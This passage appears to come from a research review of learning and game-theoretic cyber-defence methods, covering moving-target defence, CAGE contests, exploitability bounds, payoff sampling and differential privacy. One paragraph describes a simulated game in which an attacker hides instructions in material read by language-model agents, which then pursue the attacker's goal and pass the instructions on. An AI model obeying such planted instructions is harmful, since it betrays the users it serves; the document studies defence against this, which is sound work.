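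When the defender's policy is fixed, each type of attacker faces a one-player problem, so it has a best response that needs no randomness. Sengupta and Kambhampati use this to split the long game into one small game per state. Each small game has a payoff table for every type of attacker, filled with Q-values estimated by Q-learning. In each state, the defender's policy is the best strategy to commit to in that small game, given the probability of each type.

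Nobody knows these tables in advance, so the program learns them. At each step, it draws a type of attacker and chooses an action for each side, usually following the current solution. It then updates the defender's estimate for attacker type i, state s, defender's move d and attack a:

Qᵢ(s, d, a) ← (1 − η) Qᵢ(s, d, a) + η [r + γ V(s′)].

The only change from ordinary Q-learning is V(s′), the defender's value under the Stackelberg solution in the next state, after the attacker has responded. The program updates the attacker's estimates in the same way. It then solves the small game again for all types, because a change in the defender's policy may give even an absent type a better attack.

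Sengupta and Kambhampati tested the method on a simulated web application with four configurations, which combine Python or PHP with MySQL or PostgreSQL and serve as the game's states. The attackers were a database specialist with 269 attacks, an amateur with 34 and a mainstream hacker with 48, all based on a public database of software flaws. The learned policy did better than random switching in all four states. In two of them, it also beat both an earlier game-theoretic policy that ignored the current configuration and a learner that didn't anticipate the attacker's reaction. In one state, that learner did worse than random switching. It kept moving to whichever configuration looked better, and the attacker changed its attack to match. A run of the new method took about 150 seconds, while a comparable method based on Nash equilibria needed more than an hour.

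The program has to simulate the attackers because learning from real ones would take far too many attacks. The test therefore shows how well the policy does if the list of types and their proportions are right. The defender never updates its belief about which type it is facing. In the office example, one Windows exploit proves that the attacker has both kinds of exploit, and the office should then go back to running Linux a third of the time. Sengupta and Kambhampati recommend such updates if the defender can interact with a real attacker.

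They also offer a proof that the learning rule converges to the equilibrium, but it has a gap. It assumes that a small change in the estimates causes only a small change in the value of a state. Suppose two attacks are worth 1.00 and 0.99 to the attacker, and the first does the defender no harm while the second does 10 units of damage. If the estimates shift by 0.02 in favour of the second attack, the attacker chooses it instead and the defender's value drops by 10. This can't happen in a zero-sum game, but a game isn't zero-sum if the defender's switching lowers its own payoff without changing the attacker's.

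### Learning from losses alone

In *Learning Effective Strategies for Moving Target Defense with Switching Costs* (Viswanathan, Bose and Paruchuri, 2023), the defender has no list of attacker types and knows only its own configurations and the cost of each switch. After every round it finds out how much it lost. The attacker can see which configurations the defender used in the past and choose its attacks accordingly.

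Researchers often judge such learners by their regret, the gap between what a learner earned and what a simpler plan would have earned. For external regret, the simpler plan is the single configuration that would have done best against the attacks that took place. The task resembles the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must find the best of several slot machines by playing them. Standard methods for that problem keep external regret after T rounds below a constant times √T, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

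This guarantee means little if the attacker reacts to the defender's moves. Suppose an attacker always prepares an exploit for the system that the office ran yesterday, and the office alternates between Linux and Windows. Every attack fails. Against those same attacks, a server that always ran Windows would have lost 3 every second day, an average of 1.5 a day. But if the office had stayed on Windows, the attacker would have prepared a Windows exploit every day, and the office would have lost 3 a day. External regret therefore measures only half of what the office gained by moving.

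Switching costs distort the comparison further. If the learner includes them in each day's payoff, external regret is calculated with a switching cost for the always-Windows plan whenever the real defender ran Linux the day before, even though a server that always runs Windows never switches.

Policy regret avoids both errors by comparing the defender's loss with what it would have lost if it had kept one configuration throughout and the attacker had reacted to that. No method can guarantee that policy regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. For example, an attacker might have an exploit that does equal damage on both systems, but give up for good if the office starts with Windows and attack every day if it starts with Linux. An office that starts with Linux then loses every day, whatever it does later. Its external regret is zero, because either system would have lost just as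 much to the same attacks, but its policy regret grows by a day's loss every day. However the office picks its first system, either this attacker or one that reacts the opposite way makes that choice wrong at least half the time.

Viswanathan and colleagues therefore compare methods by experiment. Their simpler method, FPL-MTD, keeps an estimate of the average payoff from each configuration. In most rounds it subtracts a random amount and the switching cost from each estimate, then picks the configuration with the highest result. With probability 0.7%, it picks one completely at random instead. The defender sees a payoff only for the configuration it used, so it divides that payoff by the probability of picking it. It estimates this probability by repeating the random choice until the same configuration comes up again.

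A second method, FPL-MaxMin, uses more information: which flaws each configuration has, how common each type of attacker is, and which flaw each attack targeted. It estimates the damage from each flaw and picks the configuration whose worst flaws are least harmful, after allowing for switching costs.

On the four-configuration web application, no method was best against every attacker. The earlier game-theoretic policy knew all the payoffs but switched about 500 times in 1,000 rounds, and the penalties for switching greatly lowered its score. Viswanathan and colleagues also generated 20 larger problems with 10 to 20 configurations and 500 to 800 flaws. On these, both new methods did about as well as the game-theoretic policy without knowing any payoffs in advance. Sengupta and Kambhampati's learner did worse, but it had only 50 training games of ten steps each, because every step requires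 solving a hard optimisation problem.

Both methods require the defender to know how much it lost in each round, which is the main practical difficulty. Defacing the office's website causes an obvious loss, but the office may not discover for months that someone has quietly copied its customer records. In the server-control game, the defender never sees whether a probe succeeded, so it couldn't run either method.

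### Planning ahead and adapting quickly

FPL-MTD also looks only one round ahead. Bose, Paruchuri and Kumar (2024), in *A Factored MDP Approach to Moving Target Defense with Dynamic Threat Modeling*, combine learning about the attacker with planning over many steps. Their defender describes each configuration by its parts, such as its programming language and database, to keep the planning manageable. It estimates how likely each type of attacker is after each possible switch, and predicts the loss from attacks as

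Σ (probability of the type) × (its chance of success) × (damage if it succeeds).

The defender knows the last two numbers for familiar attacker types. After a successful attack, it identifies the attacker's type or labels it "unknown", then revises the probabilities and plans again. In the experiments, past successful attacks lost half their weight at every step, so one from ten steps earlier counted about a thousandth as much as a new one. The estimate for a given switch therefore mostly reflects the latest successful attack after that switch. This lets the defender react quickly but also makes it easy to mislead.

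In the main test, the web application faced a familiar mix of attackers until step 330. An unknown attacker then launched 90% of the attacks until step 660, when the original mix returned. The unknown attacker could do heavy damage to three of the four configurations but couldn't break into the fourth, which combined Python and PostgreSQL.

Planning helps because the benefit of switching can take more than one step to exceed the loss from the switch itself. During the crisis, a defender running PHP and MySQL loses about 72 per step on average, and moving to Python and PostgreSQL reduces this to about 1. But the switch adds a loss of 100. A defender that looks one step ahead stays because it would save only 71, even though the move would make up for the added loss by the second step. In the version where switching adds no loss, planning no longer has this advantage.

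Across the switching-cost settings, the planner's average payoff was 13% higher than that of FPL-MTD and 56% higher than that of random switching. When the attackers used the defender's past moves to choose the most harmful attack they could, the advantages were 15% and 52%. These percentages are hard to interpret because the defender also receives a constant 200 points at every step. For example, ignoring the switching cost, moving to the safe configuration in the crisis removes nearly all the loss but raises the payoff by only 56%.

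A second test used two servers that the defender could take offline. When an unknown attacker began to damage one of them, the planner kept it offline as much as possible and did 18% better than FPL-MTD. In this model, the defender is penalised when a server goes offline but not for each step that it stays offline, so this defence would be much less attractive to a business that needed the server. Bose and colleagues simulated all the attacks, so neither test shows how well the method would work with data from a live network.

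Meta-learning tries to shorten the period in which a defender knows too little about a new attack. Farooq and Zhu describe it as two loops. If θ stands for the adjustable numbers in a policy and Jᵢ(θ) for the policy's expected payoff against attack i, the inner loop adapts the policy to that attack with one or more small steps:

θ′ = θ + η ∇Jᵢ(θ).

Here, ∇Jᵢ(θ) is the direction that raises the payoff fastest. The outer loop changes the starting point θ so that the adapted policies θ′ do well on average over many attacks. A good starting policy improves quickly with a little experience, even if it doesn't initially do well against any particular attack.

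Li and Zheng applied this idea to moving-target defence in 2023. According to Bose and colleagues, Li and Zheng assume a zero-sum game with certain other properties, which turns the search for a Stackelberg equilibrium into a one-player problem. The defender trains on known attacks, adapts briefly to real ones, and then goes through a testing phase. The network is still exposed to real attacks during the short adaptation. The adaptation helps most if the new attack resembles those from training, because otherwise the prepared starting point may be no better than any other.

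### Training against a population

A defender could also train against enough attackers that it doesn't need to adapt to a new one. *PoolFlip* tests this in its version of FlipIt. Training on a weighted mixture of five scripted attackers, rather than on each in turn, raised the defender's average score against new variants from about 14 to about 32.

Most of this improvement comes from mixing the attackers. A defender trained on an equal mixture scored 27.2. Giving more weight to attackers against which the defender controlled the resource less than half the time raised the score to 32.3. With a stricter target of 70%, the score fell to 20.1, although the defender controlled the resource more of the time against the original attackers.

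The new attackers were also quite similar to the old ones. All seven were versions of the training scripts with different timing, and six acted less often than the originals. For example, one took over the resource every six steps instead of every four. The seventh attacked in bursts of six moves instead of three. The best defender scored only 4.2 against it, compared with 27.1 against the original bursts.

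Three of the attacker variants account for over 80% of the gap between the defender trained on the weighted mixture and the one trained on the attackers in turn. Two of them act every six steps, which suggests that the defender trained on the attackers in turn had learned the four-step rhythm of its training opponents. The results are good evidence that mixed training reduces this kind of overfitting. They are much weaker evidence about attackers with a different plan, and nobody trained an attacker to beat the finished defender.

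### The CAGE challenges

FlipIt has no network, so researchers also test defenders in the CAGE challenges, public contests run in the CybORG simulator. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023) reports that the organisers design the attackers specifically for each scenario. CAGE Challenge 2 simulates an office network with user computers, company servers and an operational section, where one server runs a critical service. The attacker starts on a user computer and tries to disrupt that service. The defender can inspect machines, set up decoys, remove malicious programs, or restore a machine to a clean state.

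All scores are zero or negative. At each step the defender loses 0.1 points for each compromised user computer and 1 for each compromised server, plus 10 if the attacker disrupts the critical service. It also loses 1 point for restoring a machine, because this interrupts legitimate users. The two active attackers are scripted. B-line knows the layout and heads straight for the critical server, while Meander takes over every machine it finds along the way. A third opponent does nothing. According to *Beyond CAGE* (2022), a defender's final score is the sum of its results against all three in games of 30, 50 and 100 steps.

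The defender doesn't know which script it is facing, but it can prepare for each of them. The winner of the first challenge trained one policy against B-line and another against Meander, then trained a third to choose between them. CardiffUni, which won the second challenge, also used separate policies but chose between them with a hand-written rule. Both designs are effective against two known types of attacker, but neither includes a policy for an attacker that follows a different plan.

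Bugs in the simulator have probably also affected what defenders learn. *CybORG++* (2024) lists several defender actions that don't work as intended in Challenge 2, including a decoy that the simulator treats as a different one. Part of a high score may therefore come from adapting to these bugs.

*Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model* (Le and Stadler, 2025) gave the defender an explicit belief about the network's hidden state. There are around 10³⁹ possible states, too many to calculate this belief exactly, so the program keeps a collection of guesses, each a complete simulated state of the network. At every step it picks a guess, simulates the defender's last action and the attacker's response, and keeps the result if the simulated alerts match the real ones. It repeats this until it has a full new collection. A state that appears more often in the collection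 is more likely to be the true one.

The policy receives only one guess, drawn at random from the collection. If 57% of the guesses show a compromised server, then 57% of the time the policy treats the server as definitely compromised, and otherwise as definitely safe. A policy that received the percentage could wait until the risk passed a threshold, as in Datar and Dujardin's model.

The method still did well, scoring −12.8 against B-line and −11.6 against Meander in games of 100 steps, compared with CardiffUni's published −13.8 and −16.6. With 100 games per result, the difference against B-line could easily be due to chance, but the difference against Meander is far too large for that.

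However, Le and Stadler trained a separate defender for each attacker, so no defender had to work out which attacker it was facing. Each guess also depends on a simulation of that attacker's fixed script. If a real attacker departed from the script, there might be no simulated state that matched the alerts, and the procedure as written would then search forever.

### Attackers that learn too

In *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics*, Hemberg, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained attackers and defenders for CAGE Challenge 4, a larger contest in which five defending programs protect different parts of several connected networks. They used evolutionary algorithms, which keep a population of strategies, copy the better ones and make random changes. In some runs one side evolved against a fixed opponent, and in others both sides evolved.

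When only the defenders evolved, the first random population already contained a defender that scored 0, the best possible score, so a perfect score against that fixed attacker required no learning. When both sides evolved, their best scores were lower and went up and down. The resulting defenders weren't necessarily worse, because their opponents were also improving.

Hemberg and colleagues didn't test both groups against the same new attackers, so we can't tell which training method produces better defenders. The experiments were also small, with ten strategies per population and games of 75 steps.

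Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos (2026) test this more directly in *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*. They trained new attackers specifically to beat two strong defenders from Challenge 2, CardiffUni and KEEP. KEEP's neural network can handle changes in the computer network's layout. In some versions, the attackers also had abilities that neither defender had met in training. These were flooding a machine with traffic and using a stealthy exploit that the defender's routine monitoring detects 10% of the time, instead of the usual 95%.

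An attacker must complete many steps before it can disrupt the critical server, and the contest's scoring gives it little guidance along the way. Potteiger and colleagues therefore also trained attackers with extra rewards for each stage, such as breaking into a company server and then reaching the operational one. They trained each attacker four times and kept the most successful version. The table shows the share of steps in which the attacker disrupted the critical service, averaged over 1,000 games.

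| Defender | New abilities | Scripted attackers | Attacker trained on the contest's scoring | Attacker trained with rewards for each stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CardiffUni | None | 0 | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| CardiffUni | Flooding | 0 | 0.04 | 0.61 |
| CardiffUni | Stealthy exploit | 0 | 0.07 | 0.72 |
| CardiffUni | Both | 0 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| KEEP | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| KEEP | Flooding | 0 | 0 | 0.43 |
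| KEEP | Stealthy exploit | 0 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| KEEP | Both | 0 | 0.15 | 0.63 |

A defender can score highly against scripted attackers and still be vulnerable to others, as the first row shows. CardiffUni won the contest and kept both scripts away from the critical service. But an attacker with the same abilities that was trained against CardiffUni disrupted the service two-thirds of the time. CardiffUni could recognise and stop the two scripts' plans, but the network still had weaknesses that neither plan exploited.

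The same row also shows that a test with a trained attacker can make a defender look safer than it is. If Potteiger and colleagues had used only the contest's scoring, their attacker would have succeeded 3% of the time and CardiffUni would have looked safe. The attacker's success rate of zero against KEEP in the version without new abilities is encouraging, but a better-trained attacker might still succeed.

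Potteiger and colleagues then retrained KEEP against a mixture of the new attacker and the two scripts. When the attacker had both new abilities, its success fell from 0.63 to 0, and KEEP's score rose from −894 to −40. When the attacker had only the stealthy exploit, its success fell from 0.71 to 0.08. KEEP scored slightly worse against the scripts, going from about −15 to between −18 and −25 against B-line, but neither script reached the critical service.

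The attacker stayed fixed while KEEP retrained, and the final test used that same attacker. This is only half a round of the double oracle method, which would next train a new attacker against the retrained KEEP. Without that step, the retrained KEEP's zero has the same limitation as CardiffUni's zero against the scripts, because in both tests the attacker had not been trained against that defender.

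Retraining also requires developers to understand the new ability well enough to simulate it. Potteiger and colleagues knew both new abilities in advance and designed the stages of the attack by hand. A defender that meets a technique its developers don't know has to rely on its old policy until they have understood the attack, added it to the simulator and trained an attacker to use it well.

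## How far can a computed equilibrium be trusted on a larger network?

A defender can keep every familiar attacker out and still have weaknesses that a new attacker could learn to use. Exploitability measures how much those weaknesses matter. It is the most that either player could gain by leaving a proposed pair of strategies while the other player keeps to its own. If the defender uses the mixed strategy p and the attacker uses q, Lanier and colleagues define it as

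exploitability = max { max U_D(d, q) − U_D(p, q), max U_A(p, a) − U_A(p, q) }.

U_D and U_A are the defender's and attacker's average payoffs. The inner maxima range over all defender policies d and all attacker policies a. Exploitability is zero in a Nash equilibrium and positive everywhere else. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) averages the two gains instead of taking the larger one.

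Suppose the office chooses between Linux and Windows by tossing a fair coin, and the attacker prepares the Linux exploit with probability 1/3. The attacker gains 2 a day on average, but could gain 3 by always preparing the Linux exploit. The office loses 2 on average whichever system it runs, so it can't gain by changing. The exploitability of this pair of strategies is therefore 1.

### Why a measured value is only a lower bound

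Calculating exploitability requires each player's exact best response, which is impractical to compute in large games. Timbers and colleagues describe the calculation as barely feasible for a form of poker with about 10¹⁴ decision points and intractable for one with about 10¹⁶⁰. Researchers instead hold the strategy fixed, train an opponent against it, and measure how much the opponent gains.

Testing a defence against a weak attacker can make it look safer than it is. Suppose someone tests the office's coin toss with an attacker that has only learned to use the Windows exploit. That attacker gains 1.5 a day, less than the 2 a day gained by the strategy it would replace, so the test finds no weakness even though the true exploitability is 1. Apart from simulation noise, measured exploitability can be too low but never too high.

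Timbers and colleagues tested a neural-network opponent in games small or simple enough that the largest possible gain against a given player is known. In Leduc poker, a miniature form of poker, the network achieved 86% of that gain against a player who acts at random and 93% against a trained one. In a simplified version of Texas hold'em, it achieved 99% against a random player but only 69% against one who always calls. An older method with hand-written poker rules achieved only 65% against the random player but 99% against the one who always calls. It therefore makes sense to try several kinds of opponent and report the largest gain.

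A strong opponent may not expose the full extent of a player's weakness if it hasn't trained against that player. In Leduc poker, a player close to equilibrium won 0.72 per game from the trained player, while an opponent that had learned to exploit the trained player won about 2.2. Similarly, in the previous section, a specially trained attacker exposed a weakness in CardiffUni that the contest's scripts had not.

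Timbers and colleagues also suggest recording how much training the opponent needs to find a weakness. A chess program that loses only to one brilliant line of play is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, but its weakness is much harder to find. This record would be useful to a network defender, though a real attacker may find the weakness faster than the tester's program did.

### When has a program found an equilibrium?

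An exact equilibrium has an exploitability of zero. An approximate equilibrium, in the strict sense, has a proof that its exploitability is below some number. An empirical equilibrium has no such proof. The term means only that the program's learned responses have stopped improving on the current strategies.

Papers often use "approximate" for the last of these as well. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, for example, uses "approximate equilibrium" for what its program returns as soon as neither side's learned response does better than its current mixture.

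The two players' responses can also differ in quality. *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (Frost, Amir and Bopardikar, 2026) studies a game in which attackers choose from a fixed library of policies. The defending team has a single policy but can limit which parts of the map each member sees. The program checks every attack in the library but uses a neural network to search for good limits on what the defenders see. On a map of city streets with 200 locations, this method reduced the expected number of captured flags from two to zero.

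Frost and colleagues call their results approximate empirical equilibria because the defender's response is learned. That label is too cautious here, because no defence can do better than zero captures and the program has tried every attack in the library. The result could fail to be an equilibrium only if the estimated payoffs were wrong. However, the equilibrium covers only the attacks in that library, and a different attack could still succeed.

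Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, prove that the double oracle method can need exponentially many steps in partially observable stochastic games, even with exact best responses and however it chooses between equally good ones. This is a worst case, and a particular network game may be far easier. But if a program with learned responses stops after four or five rounds, that alone doesn't show whether the game was easy or the learner was weak.

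### Too many actions to compare

A learner is more likely to be weak on a larger network because the number of possible actions grows so fast. In the simulator *CyGym*, a player can act on any group of devices at once. There are 1,024 possible groups in a network of ten devices and about 10³⁰ in a network of a hundred. With 10,000 devices, the number of groups has more than 3,000 digits. The player also has to choose what to do to the group.

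In CyGym, each device has an operating system, applications and a stream of jobs to run, and the defender earns value for completed jobs. The exploits come from NIST's public vulnerability database. The defender can clean or update devices, restore the network from a saved state, block connections, or scan for unusual activity, all of which lower its payoff or interrupt work. The main case study imitates Volt Typhoon, a state-sponsored hacking campaign that US agencies say has been breaking into critical infrastructure since at least 2021. The study's standard network has ten devices, and the attacker controls some of them at the start.

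DOAR, CyGym's method for finding responses, considers one device at a time instead of listing all the groups. For each device, a neural network called a critic estimates the value of every action on that device alone. DOAR keeps the five actions with the highest estimates and picks one of them at random, favouring higher estimates. It then merges the picks into one joint action. The work therefore grows in proportion to the number of devices rather than the number of groups.

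This shortcut can miss actions that work only in combination, as the paper on CyGym acknowledges. Suppose two routes lead to the office's database server. Blocking either one achieves nothing while the other is open, so DOAR may give both blocks low scores and never find the combination that would protect the server. As published, the merged action also has only one type, so DOAR does the same thing to two devices even when the best choice is to scan one and update the other.

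The paper's defence is that the double oracle method needs only a better response, not the best one, to keep going. But DOAR may stop finding better responses because the remaining improvements require coordinated actions that it can't detect.

The evidence that DOAR reaches an approximate equilibrium consists of comparisons with a few simple strategies. Against DOAR's attacker, DOAR's defender scores −14.7, compared with −38.4 for doing nothing and −442 for a fixed schedule of weekly scans and monthly resets. Against DOAR's defender, DOAR's attacker scores 1,328, compared with 1,085 for random attacks and 971 for no further attacks. Neither player gains by switching to any of these alternatives, but they are very weak strategies, and comparing against them gives only a lower bound on exploitability.

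The uncertainty also affects conclusions about network size. In CyGym's experiments, larger networks had a higher share of compromised devices, and their defenders scanned less. CyGym attributes the reduced scanning to each scan being less worthwhile on a large network, because it covers a smaller part of it. That is plausible, but learning also gets harder as the network grows, so the defenders may have been further from their best responses.

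### Acting on a few devices at a time

*A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2026) extends the method to much larger networks. Its version, MetaDOAR, adds a small neural network that scores each device's current relevance, based on the player's observation and on facts about the device, such as its number of connections and whether the attacker owns it. DOAR can then act only on the highest-scoring devices. In the experiments, it could choose among three devices in a network of 1,000, four in a network of 10,000 and five in a network of 20,000.

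The scoring network learns from the rewards that follow each selection. If a player does well, the scores of the selected devices rise, whether or not those devices were responsible. MetaDOAR also saves the critic's estimates and reuses each one until the device or one of its neighbours changes, or the estimate is too old.

Lanier and Vorobeychik report the average payoff per device. The last column below multiplies their figure for MetaDOAR by the number of devices.

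| Devices | DOAR, per device | MetaDOAR, per device | MetaDOAR, whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24.88 | 51.52 | 515 |
| 50 | 0.008 | 2.97 | 149 |
| 100 | 0.996 | 1.50 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 0.070 | 0.140 | 140 |
| 10,000 | 0.006 | 0.010 | 100 |

MetaDOAR had the highest average score at every size for which scores were reported, ahead of DOAR and five other learning methods. But each setting had only two training runs, and with ten devices the runs differed so much that MetaDOAR's lead over the next-best method, 51.5 to 50.0, is not meaningful. At 20,000 devices, Lanier and Vorobeychik report only speed and memory use, so there is no evidence of how well MetaDOAR played. It could still run at that size, while several of the other methods ran out of memory.

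A higher score in this table may not mean a better defence. The figures appear to average the attacker's and the defender's payoffs, so a high score could mean that the attacker did well. The average also doesn't measure exploitability, because both players can score highly even when one of them could do much better by changing strategy. Lanier and Vorobeychik describe the game as zero-sum, but the average payoff in a zero-sum game is always zero, so the game they simulated must be a different one.

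Another reason for doubt is that the total payoff stays between 100 and 150 as the network grows from 50 devices to 10,000, even though the attacker also starts with more devices. This may mean that the players have learned to use only a small part of the network. Letting MetaDOAR choose from more devices didn't help. In a network of 1,000 devices, the average payoff was about 139 with the standard number to choose from, about 139 with five times as many, and 135 with fifty times as many. Perhaps only a few devices matter in this game, or DOAR can't make good use of the others.

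Lanier and Vorobeychik also prove a limit on how much a player loses by ignoring most devices. Let Δ be the largest drop in value, in any state, from choosing the best action on the selected devices instead of the best action on all devices. The player's total loss is then at most

Δ / (1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor. Each step can lose up to Δ, and the losses add up as Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ and so on. With the experiments' discount factor of 0.99, the limit is 100 times Δ.

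The proof assumes that the opponent's strategy is fixed, that the player can work out the relevant state of the network from its observations, and that the player always picks the best action on the selected devices. It doesn't account for errors in the critic or in the saved estimates. Above all, nobody has measured Δ. Measuring it would require finding the best action on the whole network, which MetaDOAR is designed to avoid. The formula explains how the error builds up, but it doesn't yet give a value for the exploitability of any of these strategies.

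### Too many payoffs to measure

The other obstacle is the payoff table, which requires many simulated games for every pair of policies. With 21 policies per side there are 441 pairs, so even four games per pair add up to 1,764. Faster simulators help, but they are often faster because they leave out details of the network.

Lanier and colleagues propose simulating only the pairs that matter most to the equilibrium and predicting the rest. Their method, Regret-Weighted Payoff Sampling, trains several small neural networks on all the payoffs measured so far. Where the networks disagree, the prediction is uncertain. The program solves many slightly different versions of the predicted game to see which policies the players are likely to use. It then gives each unsimulated pair the score

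(defender's probability) × (attacker's probability) × (uncertainty)

and simulates the pair with the highest score. The probabilities are averages over the different versions, adjusted so that none is zero.

The program instead picks a pair at random in about one choice out of seven. The prediction model may receive only a description of how each policy acts in a few test situations, and two policies can act alike there but differently elsewhere. Lanier and colleagues prove that any rule without randomness that uses only such descriptions and past results can miss a policy that would break the equilibrium.

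The older way of judging the result is of little use if the program deliberately leaves some payoffs inaccurate, because it depends on the largest error anywhere in the table. Tuyls and colleagues showed that if this error is τ, an equilibrium of the estimated game has an exploitability of at most 2τ in the true game. The factor of 2 arises because the estimate may overstate the value of a player's current strategy by τ and understate the value of an alternative by τ.

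This example rescales the payoffs in the office's game to run from 0 to 1 and adds an attack that floods the server with traffic. Each cell gives the defender's estimated payoff, then the attacker's.

| Defender's payoff, attacker's payoff | Linux exploit | Windows exploit | Flooding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server runs Linux | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0.9, 0.1 |
| Server runs Windows | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.7, 0.1 |

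In the equilibrium, both players again choose Linux with probability 1/3 and Windows with probability 2/3. The attacker averages about 0.33 and never floods the server, because flooding earns it only 0.1.

Now suppose the 0.7 is wrong and the defender's true payoff there is 0.3. The largest error is 0.4, so the older bound allows the defender a regret (what it could gain by switching to another policy) of up to 0.8, which is most of the payoff range. But the attacker never floods the server, so the error can't affect the defender's choice and the true regret is 0.

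Lanier and colleagues' bound takes this into account by weighting each error by how often the opponent uses that column:

defender's regret ≤ 2 × max over i of Σ qⱼ |errorᵢⱼ|,

where i is one of the defender's policies and qⱼ is the probability of attack j. The probability of flooding is 0, so the bound is 0 as well. If the attacker flooded the server a tenth of the time and the other payoffs were correct, the bound would be 2 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.08.

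An error in the attacker's payoff from flooding would be more serious. If flooding were actually worth 0.5 on both systems, the attacker could gain about 0.17 by switching to it. The corresponding bound for the attacker weights errors by the defender's probabilities, and since the defender uses both systems, this error would count in full. A program can therefore do without many of the defender's payoffs against unused attacks, but it needs the attacker's expected payoff from each of those attacks against the defender's current mixture.

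The number of policy pairs to simulate depends on how many policies the equilibrium uses. With 21 policies per side and two in use on each side, simulating 80 of the 441 pairs is enough to remove all prediction error from the bound. With twelve in use on each side, the number rises to 360, which avoids few simulations.

### How well payoff sampling works

On artificial games with known payoffs, the tightest version of the new bound overestimated exploitability by a median factor of 2.3, compared with 11.4 for the older bound. But this version requires the true payoffs, so an analyst can't calculate it for a real simulator.

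Lanier and colleagues therefore also offer a certificate that needs only simulated results. It assumes that every unsimulated alternative earns the maximum payoff, and it adds an allowance for random noise. With four games per pair, the certificate guaranteed only that exploitability was below about 0.94 in two of the artificial games, where the true averages were 0.017 and 0.038. Guaranteeing 0.10 with 80 pairs would take about 8,000 simulated games, and guaranteeing 0.05 would take over 32,000, about 18 times as many as simulating the whole table four times. Proving that an equilibrium is good can therefore take far more simulation than finding it.

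The tests on CyGym used six policies per side. Of the 36 payoffs, 25 were already known. After simulating one of the other 11 pairs, Regret-Weighted Payoff Sampling reached the lowest exploitability any method achieved, while simpler methods needed most of the 11. Choosing pairs at random but keeping the prediction model worked almost as well, so most of the benefit came from the predictions.

The other main test was a new game in which the machines on the network are language-model agents. The attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, and the agent then pursues the attacker's goal, often while still completing its assigned task. A captured agent can pass the instructions on to others. The defender can audit an agent, give it a corrective prompt, reset it or cut its connections. The attacker doesn't see resets and has to probe agents to find out which ones it still controls.

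Each side had seven policies in this game, and 13 of the 49 payoffs were still unknown. The method again reached the lowest exploitability after simulating one pair. Choosing pairs at random required simulating four, so the scoring rule did help here. In a third simulator, Cyberwheel, the method had no advantage because the differences between policies were smaller than the random noise in the results.

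In all three simulators, Lanier and colleagues measured exploitability only within these small sets of policies. A value near zero means that neither player would gain much by switching to another of its six or seven policies. An attacker trained from scratch against the defender's mixture might still do much better.

### The gap between simulator and network

In all these bounds, the "true" payoffs are the simulator's own long-run averages. Lanier and colleagues note that their bound would also cover errors in the simulator, but they don't consider such errors. Using the bound that way would require knowing how far each simulated payoff is from the payoff on the real network. Tests on emulated networks can provide some of this information.

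More simulation doesn't reduce this kind of error, because it only makes the estimates of the simulator's wrong payoffs more precise. Suppose the office's simulator underestimates how long Windows takes to rebuild and so overstates the defender's payoff on Windows by 0.2 against every attack. However many games it simulated, the office would still run Windows two-thirds of the time, even though it could gain about 0.13 by always running Linux against the same attacker.

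Actions that the simulator leaves out are even harder to allow for. CyGym includes exploits that the defender has never seen, but it assumes that the defender knows the probability distribution they come from. An attack technique missing from the simulator has no column in the payoff table, so no bound on errors in that table can cover it. *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents* (Palmer, Swaby and colleagues, 2025) uses the double oracle method to evaluate learned defenders and describes the assurance of such defenders as an open challenge.

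## How does differential privacy choose the disguise?

Ye and colleagues apply differential privacy to obfuscation, whereas most of the defenders in the last few sections change or restore real machines. They use a version of the Cyber Deception Game that has many rounds and lets the number of machines on display change.

### What an attacker can learn by counting

Ye and colleagues start from a leak in a network of three machines. Machines 1 and 2 have configuration A, and machine 3 has configuration B. The attacker knows how many machines have each configuration, but not which ones. The defender then removes machine 3, and the count for B falls to zero. The attacker can now work out that machine 3 had B and the other two have A. If the defender later adds a fourth machine and the count for B rises by one, the attacker can tell that the new machine has B.

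The leak requires an attacker who can't see individual configurations but has accurate totals, perhaps from the office's software licence reports. The attacker learns about one machine by comparing the totals before and after a change. The defender could prevent this by making the totals inaccurate, and differential privacy gives a rule for how inaccurate they need to be.

### Differential privacy and its two main tools

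Statisticians have the same problem when they publish totals about people. If a hospital reports 41 patients with a disease on Monday and 42 on Tuesday, anyone who knows that Alice was the only new patient learns her diagnosis. Differential privacy limits what one person's record can reveal in this way. According to NIST, large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have used it successfully.

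The definition compares two datasets that differ by one record, which are called neighbours. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for all neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The number ε is the privacy budget. With ε = 0.3, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most 1.35. Someone who starts out 50% sure that a certain record is in the data can therefore end up at most 57% sure.

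The guarantee holds whatever else an observer knows, but it doesn't stop anyone from learning general facts. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2017), an updated version of the 2006 paper that introduced the definition, gives the example of a study that links smoking to lung disease. Anyone who knows that Alice smokes will conclude that she is at high risk, but they would conclude the same if the study had left her out.

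The simplest differentially private procedure is an old survey technique. Each person answers a yes-or-no question truthfully with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε) and otherwise gives the opposite answer. With ε = 0.3, people tell the truth only 57% of the time. Researchers can still estimate how many people's true answer is yes, but with 100 people the estimate is typically off by about 33.

If a trusted party holds the true answers, it can do much better by adding noise once, to the total. How much noise it needs depends on the query's sensitivity Δ, the most that one record can change the result. For a simple count, Δ is 1. The Laplace mechanism adds a random number x drawn with density

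(1 / 2b) × exp(−|x| / b), where b = Δ / ε.

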